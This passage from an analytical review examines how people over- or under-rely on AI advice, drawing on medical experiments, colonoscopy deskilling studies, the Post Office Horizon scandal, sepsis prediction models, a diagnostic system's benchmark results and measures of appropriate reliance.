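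Some of this is ordinary deference to advice. In another experiment in the same review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. But an AI system can advise hundreds of hospitals at once, so its errors can affect far more doctors than a human expert's can.

### Errors that look right

The largest of these experiments supports the claim that plausible errors are harder to catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had written the values themselves and copied the kinds of mistake that real language models make. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

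Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Only 21% of participants accepted one value that was correct but took technical knowledge to confirm. Difficulty made them bad at judging the AI's answers in general, which is a wider problem than excessive trust.

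Beck and colleagues also tested whether a good start makes people less careful. The first three values were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no difference to how participants handled the remaining seven. The result counts against the idea that trust forms within minutes, but a test with only ten tables can't show how people would behave after months of reliable service.

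Making values harder to reject had a small effect. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer values, both incorrect and correct, so their accuracy was almost the same as the others' (68% against 66%).

People with a low opinion of AI were more accurate than its admirers, but this result depends on how often the AI was wrong. It made errors in four of the seven tables, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted everything 43%. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct values. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, that habit could easily have made them less accurate than the admirers.

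### Doctors with contrary evidence in front of them

Two experiments tested whether doctors would notice from their own results that an AI was wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited 223 physicians online and asked them to decide whether to give an unproven drug to patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

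In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label. The physicians treated 89% of the "high" patients but only 56% of the "low" ones. Had they treated both groups at the "high" rate, about ten more of the 30 "low" patients would have received the drug, and roughly five more would have recovered. On a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones, so on average they were about right for the patients from whom they often withheld it.

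In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled "high" and 37% of those labelled "low". They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. The labels caused the gap between the groups, but they may not have caused the belief that the drug worked at all, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway. Every physician saw the labels, so the experiment cannot show how much of that belief the AI caused.

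Vinas and colleagues concede that deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no reason to think the labels were untested, and work in a profession that trains them to follow validated protocols. But they had 60 results in front of them, and on average their ratings followed the labels.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a good system goes bad, the situation identified in the earlier arithmetic. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal. All 48 learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.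 In the last ten, the picture of the sound also did not match the audio, a further clue that something had broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had classified each recording on their own before seeing the advice, and their unaided performance did not decline, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block onwards, the physicians did better than the AI but worse than they would have without it. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, though 18 said it had changed when asked directly.

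Asking people to make a judgment before they see the machine's advice is a common proposal for keeping them alert, but it did not help in this experiment. In the last block, the physicians who judged first scored 52%, while those who saw the advice first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but there is no sign of the expected benefit. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the machine. The physicians' confidence in their first judgments fell as the experiment went on, although those judgments were as good as before.

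In the first block of the same study, physicians relied too little on the AI. It was right nine times out of ten, so physicians who had copied it every time would have scored 90% instead of 81%. They rejected too much good advice and accepted too much bad advice because they could not tell the two apart well enough.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after.

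The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 21% of the original rate, though news reports often call it a 6% fall.

The AI may not have been the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. He also doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Doctors who had got used to the AI may have looked less carefully without it, which would still harm patients but be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

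A later study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but once adjusted for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their initial one.

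The Norwegian study deserves more weight because it was prospective and much larger, but it does not invalidate the Polish one. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using the AI runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. That excludes the Polish estimate of 31% lower, but not a smaller loss. The Norwegian study also did not count the smallest polyps, where a loss might show first. Together, the two studies make a large, general loss of skill seem unlikely, at least over months.

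Even a real loss would have to be weighed against what the AI adds. After AI was introduced in Poland, doctors still performed 47% of colonoscopies without it. A trial of 1,058 patients that Sánchez reviews found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 20.3% to 29.1%. If the Polish doctors gained the same 8.8 points when they used AI and lost six points when they did not, they would have found adenomas in nearly two more patients per hundred overall. If they gained nothing from AI, like the experienced Norwegians, but still lost six points without it, they would have found adenomas in about three fewer patients per hundred.

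People can also adopt a system's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers classified tissue samples with a simulated AI that was right about 50 of 60 samples but always wrong about one type. When they later worked without it, they kept making the same mistake.

### The Post Office and its computer

Institutions can also trust a computer too much. The most notorious example is Horizon, an accounting system that the British Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, responsible for it. Many subpostmasters used their own savings to cover shortfalls. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon's figures.

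Many subpostmasters had said from the start that the figures were wrong, but the Post Office's helpline told some of them that nobody else was having trouble. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls and that its first version was not remotely robust. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the Post Office had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

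The law made it harder for subpostmasters to argue that Horizon was at fault. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not. Subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu, which ran the system, held the records of Horizon's faults. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it.

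A system can be very reliable overall and still provide weak evidence in a particular dispute. Suppose that software creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly branch accounts, and that a subpostmaster steals in another one of every 10,000. The software is right 99.99% of the time, yet a shortfall is as likely to come from a fault as from a theft. In a network of 12,000 branches, these faults would wrongly implicate about 14 people a year.

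Blind trust only partly explains the prosecutions. People at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew of faults and did not disclose them, and the Post Office had money and a reputation to protect. But the prosecutions also depended on magistrates, juries and defence lawyers who had no such motive and mostly took the figures as sound. The case is an argument against letting a computer's output settle a dispute about whether the computer is right, but not for going back to paper accounts.

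### Planted errors and real ones

Many of the experiments share a weakness as evidence of harm, because the researchers planted errors at far higher rates than a good system makes. The advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main test and 57% of the scored emissions tables. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues gave 295 people advice on whether photographs of faces were real or computer-generated, and half of it was wrong. High error rates make sense for studying how people react to errors, since a realistic rate might yield one error in an afternoon. But these experiments show that people are susceptible to bad advice, not that they would be better off without advice.

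The net effect depends on how often the system is wrong. Let *e* be its error rate, *r* the person's accuracy when the advice is right, and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. Their accuracy with the system is then

(1 − *e*)*r* + *ew*.

If *u* is their accuracy without it, and is the same in both kinds of case, the system helps as long as

*e* < (*r* − *u*)/(*r* − *w*).

The table applies the first formula to Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists, on the assumption that the error rate would not change how they react to right suggestions or to wrong ones.

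| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Accuracy of inexperienced readers | Accuracy of very experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (as in the experiment) | 62% | 71% |
| 10% | 74% | 79% |
| 2% | 79% | 82% |

Readers would probably become less watchful as errors became rarer. At a 2% error rate this would hardly matter, because their accuracy would fall by less than one point even if they caught none of the errors. Whether they would do better without the suggestions depends on their unaided accuracy, which Sánchez's account does not include. If inexperienced readers were right 75% of the time on their own, suggestions would help them as long as fewer than 8% were wrong. If they were right 70% of the time, the limit would be 16%.

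The eye-tracking study does have an unaided baseline, and its readers' detection rate fell 32 percentage points below it on cancers that the software missed. If the software misses one cancer in ten, readers need to gain only about four points on the other nine to find as many cancers overall as they would unaided. If it misses three in ten, they need to gain about 14 points on the other seven.

Trials with real systems measure this net effect directly, because their results include the effects of any over-reliance on the system's errors. The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists diagnosed a narrowed heart valve with and without a real AI.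 Those who accepted more of its advice generally improved more, although the average gain was small and could have been due to chance. On this evidence, a well-tested system does more good than harm even when people rely on it too much.

However, some systems in use have not been well tested. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alarms were false. The error rates in the experiments are not exaggerated for a system like that.

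A system that performs well on average can also have periods when it performs badly. Suppose that a system adds five correct diagnoses per 100 patients when it works, but loses 20 per 100 after a faulty update. It does net harm if it is faulty more than a fifth of the time, or about ten weeks a year. A fault found within days does little harm, but one that lasts for months can wipe out the benefit. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound study did not notice that their system was failing. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice, because they can track a system's output across thousands of patients.

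## The case that refusal can be right even when the system scores better

The arguments so far rest on how many errors people make with a system and without it. Some people who refuse a system accept that it scores better but don't think that is enough reason to use it. They may doubt that it would do as well on their own patients. They may belong to a group it serves badly, or want something the score doesn't measure. Or they may think a person should make the decision and answer for it, even if that means more mistakes.

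### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. The system starts with a short summary of the case, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians 47%. These leads are far larger than those the formulas usually had in Meehl's comparisons.

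The physicians scored 36% on the hard cases when they could consult textbooks and online references, but 22% when they could not. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), barred 21 generalist physicians from looking anything up, partly because the published cases are online. Those physicians scored 20% and the system 80%, a fourfold lead that shrank to just over twofold when physicians could use references.

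Doctors can also ask a colleague or refer the patient, but Microsoft did not test specialist teams. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a family doctor with a puzzling cancer case would normally send the patient to an oncologist. The right comparison therefore depends on where the patient is. According to *SDBench*, a page on the test by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the journal's cases come from the records of Massachusetts General Hospital. A patient with access to a hospital like that has less to lose by refusing the system than one whose only doctor is a rural generalist.

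A language model simulated the patients. It answered questions from each case file and made up plausible results for tests that the file didn't contain. In the 2025 version, physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, so the simulation seems to have worked as intended. But the physicians taking the test typed into a chat window and spent about 12 minutes on a case. They could not see how ill a patient looked, and the simulated patients did not misremember when their pain began.

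The journal's cases included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the 2025 study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary practice, and the system still led there by 33 percentage points. But diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job, and a different study from the same month looked at what language models would do next.

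### Care plans that cost three times as much

TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave 20 general-purpose language models 200 anonymised notes from clinics and emergency departments and asked for care plans. The models' plans cost an average of $314 a visit at Medicare prices, 3.2 times the $97 for the physicians' own plans. The model with the cheapest plans averaged $209. Tests accounted for just under half of the difference, and the models recommended prescriptions and referrals two to five times as often as the physicians did.

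Many of the additional tests were for patients whose physicians had ordered none. The models added tests for between 45% and 79% of these 133 patients (60 to 105 people, depending on the model). The usual additions were routine blood panels, which can give healthy people abnormal results. Laboratories commonly set the normal range for a measurement to cover the middle 95% of healthy people, so 5% of healthy people fall outside it. A comprehensive metabolic panel, one of the common additions, has 14 measurements. If they varied independently, a healthy person would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51% chance of at least one abnormal result. The measurements are related, so the true figure is lower, but many healthy people would still face a repeat test or a worrying wait.

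The physicians' plans are also an imperfect standard. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. Nobody tracked the patients afterwards, so the study can't show which plans would have served them better.

How much a system spends also depends on how developers build it. In the 2025 study of MAI-DxO, OpenAI's o3 model working alone spent $7,850 per case. The same model inside MAI-DxO, which includes a simulated doctor who objects to poor-value tests, was slightly more accurate and spent about $2,400, less than the physicians did. Telling the 20 general-purpose models to save money reduced their excess spending but did not eliminate it. The two studies are compatible because solving a hard case and recognising that a patient needs no tests are different skills, so a hospital that wants a system to avoid unnecessary tests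 has little reason to rely on its score on hard cases.

### Epic's sepsis model

The widely adopted sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases is an older example of a score that did not carry over to independent testing. Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released the model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 in 2021 and found that the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

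Before the researchers published, the university had already paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The first wave of COVID-19 may have contributed to the pause. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that in two county emergency departments, the model avoided false alarms about as well as random alerts would have, so staff who ignored it lost little.

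The gap may be partly due to the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients the doctor was already worried about. Epic released a revised version in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The revised version beat the original at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis, about twice the original's share.

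Even these better figures depend on which cases the researchers counted. On Epic's advice, they ignored the model's scores in the first hour for patients who had no blood count yet, and left out anyone who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught 42% of cases there, not 60%.

The main results also count a flag as correct if it came at any time before sepsis began, but a nurse who gets an alert needs to know whether the patient is about to become seriously ill. Staff at Michigan would have to check 69 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, and staff at Emory, the best of the four, would have to check 24. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar problem with the revised version, whose AUROC was 0.86 when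 calculated per hospital stay but 0.62 per prediction.

### How long a local test takes

The reply to these arguments is that a hospital can test the system on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend. A test elsewhere isn't enough, because they found that catching 60% of cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

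Such a test can be quick. It takes about 92 sepsis cases to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that a model catches. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the encounters studied, so 92 cases would take about 5,100 encounters, which the hospital sees in under three weeks. A small hospital with 20 encounters a day would need more than eight months. During the test, the model can run without sending alerts, as the original model did at all four sites after the switch.

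Doubt about whether a score will carry over therefore justifies a delay of weeks or months, but not a permanent refusal. (A silent test measures only accuracy, so a trial is needed to find out whether patients do better.) Microsoft plans a comparable step for MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

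Local testing can also show that a hospital should switch sooner. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original model in August 2025, three years after the better version came out.

### Better on average

A system can pass a local test and still be worse for some of the people it serves. Suppose doctors make the right decision for 80% of patients in every group. A system gets 90% right in a large group of 900 patients and 70% right in a small group of 100. Overall, the system is right for 880 of the 1,000 patients, while the doctors are right for 800. A patient in the small group would still be right to refuse it. The best policy is to use the system only for the large group and leave the small group to the doctors, which raises the total to 890.

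The cost-based program that picked too few Black patients shows that such groups exist. But a system can be less accurate for one group than another and still not deserve refusal, because the relevant comparison is with the alternative for the same group. If the doctors in the example were right for only 60% of the small group, the system's 70% would be an improvement for those patients too, and refusing it in the name of fairness would harm them.

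Subgroup results can answer this objection, as they did for age and breast density in the Swedish mammography trial. Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. But small groups are harder to check. Michigan's data included only 32 Asian patients with sepsis. If the model caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way, so a serious failing could go unnoticed. Pooling the 198 Asian patients with sepsis from all four health systems would cut the margin to about seven points.

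Some people object that results for a group don't apply to them as individuals. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, made a similar argument after a judge sentenced him with the help of a risk score from the COMPAS program. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld his sentence but ruled that risk scores must not determine a sentence. It also required a warning to judges that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.

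The warning is accurate, but it applies equally to a judge's own forecast, which rests on experience with earlier defendants. Meehl and his co-authors answered the objection with the example of Russian roulette. Someone forced to play once would choose a revolver with one bullet over a revolver with five, even though the odds describe what happens over many games. A person's individuality justifies departing from a forecast only when there is a specific reason, such as a broken leg or good evidence about a relevant group.

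### When the patient wants something else

Refusal can also be right when the system is scored on something other than what the patient cares about most. Suppose that a treatment raises a frail patient's chance of surviving the year from 70% to 78%, but requires three months in hospital. A system designed to maximize survival will recommend it. But suppose the patient cares most about time at home. If we ignore the months at home of patients who die within the year, the expected time at home is 0.78 × 9 = 7.0 months with the treatment and 0.70 × 12 = 8.4 months without it. Refusing the treatment is then not under-reliance, because it gives this patient a better expected result.

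Two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026 that such cases are common. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine." They point out that trials and guidelines are skewed towards the populations researchers have studied, while many patients have several illnesses, difficult social circumstances, or goals that differ from what the trial measured.

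Accurate predictions can burden the people they are about. The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, in *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), describes healthy people who become patients-in-waiting because a system has predicted a disease they may never get. They have more tests and appointments, and may feel irresponsible if they decline. Someone who would rather not know has a reason to refuse the prediction, however accurate it is.

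Results for subgroups can't answer this objection, since two people of the same age with the same illness may want different things. Researchers can still help by measuring more of what patients care about, including time in hospital and the effects of false alarms. The objection gives a patient good reason to decline a recommendation, or a prediction altogether, but it doesn't justify a health service rejecting the system for everybody, which would impose one patient's priorities on all the others. The different goal also has to come from the patient. A doctor who merely assumes that someone wouldn't want treatment is relying on the kind of impression that misled clinicians in Meehl's studies.

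### Someone to answer for the decision

Parsons and Rodman argue that a clinician's lasting role is accountability. Somebody has to choose which risks a patient should take and answer for the outcome, and they think no system can do this, however accurate it becomes. They also think accountability improves the decision, because a clinician who expects to see the patient again will weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

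That last claim is partly empirical, and the evidence is mixed. Fear of blame leads some doctors to practise defensive medicine, ordering tests to protect themselves rather than because the patient needs them. In the care-cost study, though, the models ordered far more than the physicians, and the researchers compared the excess to defensive medicine. Only the physicians had something to lose, but the study wasn't designed to measure the effect of accountability.

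The moral claim doesn't depend on humans getting better results. A person harmed by a decision may reasonably want someone who can explain it, apologise and bear some of the consequences. This is a reason not to let AI make the final choice in medicine, but doctors can still use it, and Parsons and Rodman urge them to embrace it. They add that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it, so signing whatever appears on the screen isn't enough. That may be hard to avoid with a good system. De Melo-Martín observes that a recommendation comes with the institution's approval, and a doctor who disagrees may have to justify the disagreement, while one who agrees doesn't have to justify agreeing in the same way.

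Accountability also matters more for some tasks than others. Machines have counted blood cells in hospital laboratories for decades, and few patients would want a technician to count them by eye just so that a person could be held responsible for the result. The case for a responsible human is much stronger in choosing a treatment, because that often means deciding what matters most, while measurement and diagnosis usually have a right answer.

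### Principled resistance and the right to a human decision

In a 2024 paper, *Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should*, Hannon, Ciriello and Gal argued more broadly that algorithm aversion, which researchers usually treat as a bias to correct, can be principled resistance. On their view, someone may understand that an algorithm is more accurate and still reject it on moral grounds.

Principled refusal is hard to tell apart from ordinary aversion, since the person refuses either way. One test is whether the person would still object if the system were perfectly accurate. Someone who gives in once it proves accurate enough was worried about accuracy. Another test is whether the person would accept a clerk who applied the same formula by hand. If so, they object to computers and not to being treated as a number. A parent who wants a human judge to decide a custody case plausibly has a principle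 at stake. The students who preferred their own answers to those of a better soldier detector had no obvious one, because nobody's dignity depends on whether a person or a machine searches a photograph for soldiers.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when these have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq considered four possible justifications for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for the state to reason properly about each individual, and harmful side effects on others. He concluded that none supports a general right, in part because human officials also generalise from past cases and often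 give poor reasons or none. Huq instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people challenge a system that is inaccurate or discriminatory.

In a 2019 article, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. Unlike a computer, a juror who convicts someone could one day be a defendant. This is a good reason to keep human juries even if software could judge better. It is a weaker reason to reject software for a tax calculation or a medical diagnosis, where the person affected mainly needs the right answer.

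### What a human decision costs

A sound moral reason for refusal does not remove the additional errors, and people who insist on a human decision should say how many they would accept. The number depends on the role they want the human to have. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the system made 100 errors and the person made 200. Requiring the person to decide every case without the system adds 100 errors. Letting people request a human decision adds about five if 5% of them do so and their cases are typical. A right of appeal, in which the system decides first and a person reviews only contested decisions, adds none if at least half of the reviewer's changes are correct.

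If MAI-DxO's results on emergency cases carried over to real patients, requiring physicians to diagnose alone would lead to 33 more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. If physicians could instead see the system's diagnosis and still chose the treatment, patients would have someone to answer for the decision, and there would probably be far fewer of these extra errors. The reduction would depend on how often physicians rejected correct diagnoses.

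It also matters who suffers the errors. Someone who refuses an AI reading of their own scan takes most of the risk personally, and most people would respect that choice. But if a court insists on judges' unaided forecasts when a tested risk score would do better, some defendants who could safely have gone home will stay in jail, and some people will become victims of those the judges wrongly released, though none of them agreed to take that risk.

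## The case for deciding case by case when to rely

Telling doctors to trust their diagnostic software more leads them to reject fewer of its correct diagnoses but accept more of its wrong ones. Telling them to trust it less has the opposite effect. People who favour deciding case by case think neither instruction solves the problem, because doctors need to get better at telling which diagnoses are right.

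Lee and See gave this view its standard form in 2004, arguing that people's trust should match what a system can do, since too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. They called this match "calibration". They also wanted trust to have good "resolution", meaning that it should rise and fall with differences in what the system can do. For example, a doctor might trust a program to the right degree on average but still have poor resolution, because she trusts it equally for every patient when it is more accurate for some than for others.

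### One dial, two errors

Suppose a person answers 100 questions, sees a system's answers, and may then change their own. At first, both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on five. Only the system is right on 25, and only the person is right on ten. The person alone therefore scores 70 and the system 85. If the person keeps every answer the system agrees with, the final score depends on the 35 disagreements. The table shows how four people might handle them.

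| Person | Follows the system when only it is right (25 questions) | Keeps own answer when only that is right (10 questions) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 10 | 8 | 78 |
| Undecided | 15 | 6 | 81 |
| Trusting | 20 | 4 | 84 |
| Discerning | 20 | 8 | 88 |

The sceptical, undecided and trusting people differ only in how readily they follow the system. Each is 20 percentage points more likely to follow it when it is right than when it is wrong. Compared with the sceptical person, the trusting person rejects good advice ten fewer times and accepts bad advice four more times. That is worthwhile here because the system is right in most disagreements, but even the trusting person scores less than the 85 they would get by copying every answer.

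Only the discerning person in the table performs better than the system. That person accepts as much good advice as the trusting person and as little bad advice as the sceptical one.

### Two measures of reliance

Two measures from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues' *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) can be calculated from the first two columns of figures. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps the right answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The undecided person scores 15/25 = 60% on the first measure and 6/10 = 60% on the second. The discerning person scores 80% on both.

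Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Under an older method that counts every case, the undecided person follows right advice on 75 of 85 questions (88%) and rejects wrong advice on only 6 of 15 (40%). This looks like serious over-reliance, but the person had already made the same mistake alone on five of the nine questions where they end up with the AI's wrong answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, found that ten used the older method and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, so rates from different studies often can't be compared.

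### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues pointed out a contradiction in counting errors case by case. A team that does worse than its AI apparently should follow it more, yet researchers often find that most of the team's losses come from accepting bad advice. The trusting person above, for example, would have scored a point higher by copying the system, but six of this person's eleven avoidable errors came from following it.

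Their solution is to split the loss in two, using four scores:

- *R*₀ is the better of the scores the person and the system get alone.
- *R* is the best possible score from choosing between their answers on each case.
- *R*ₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the system as often as this person does, but picks the cases perfectly.
- *B* is the person's actual score.

Reliance loss is the loss from following the system too often or too rarely, and it equals (*R* − *R*ₘ)/(*R* − *R*₀). Discrimination loss is the loss from following it on the wrong cases, and it equals (*R*ₘ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀).

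In the example, *R*₀ is 85 and *R* is 95, since only the five questions that both got wrong can't be answered correctly. The undecided person follows the system in 19 disagreements. Someone who chose perfectly which 19 to follow it in would score 60 + 19 + 10 = 89. The reliance loss is therefore (95 − 89)/10 = 0.6, and the discrimination loss is (89 − 81)/10 = 0.8.

| Person | Disagreements in which the person follows the system | Best score at that rate | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
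|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 12 | 82 | 78 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Undecided | 19 | 89 | 81 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Trusting | 26 | 94 | 84 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Discerning | 22 | 92 | 88 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The sceptical person would gain a lot by trusting the system more. Their discrimination loss is low because someone who rarely follows advice has few chances to follow the wrong advice. The trusting person follows the system 26 times when the ideal is 25, so telling them to change how much they trust it would achieve almost nothing, and they need to follow it on different questions instead.

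Scoring 95 would require knowing who was right in every disagreement. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower ceiling, based on patterns that recur across cases. If a system's errors are random, there is no pattern to find. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people should then always follow either their own judgment or the system, whichever is better on average.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

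People can also badly misjudge a tool's overall success rate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people a diagram-drawing tool that failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of its tasks. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. For someone who expected the same success rate to continue, the best bids were 45, 35 and 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so participants undervalued the most reliable tool most. However, they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so.

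### What explanations do

Designers often add explanations hoping people will spot bad advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Half also saw which words had most influenced the verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI misjudged half of them.

Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the disagreements where it was right (relative AI reliance) and 28% of those where it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the remaining 72%, where people rightly kept their own answers (relative self-reliance), as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, but people kept their own answers about as often when the advice was right. With explanations, they switched in 39% of disagreements where the AI was right and 31% where it was wrong. The wider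 gap suggests some real ability to tell right advice from wrong, although the rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05).

In other experiments, explanations reduced one error but increased the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Each effect could be anywhere from about 1% or less to over 20%.

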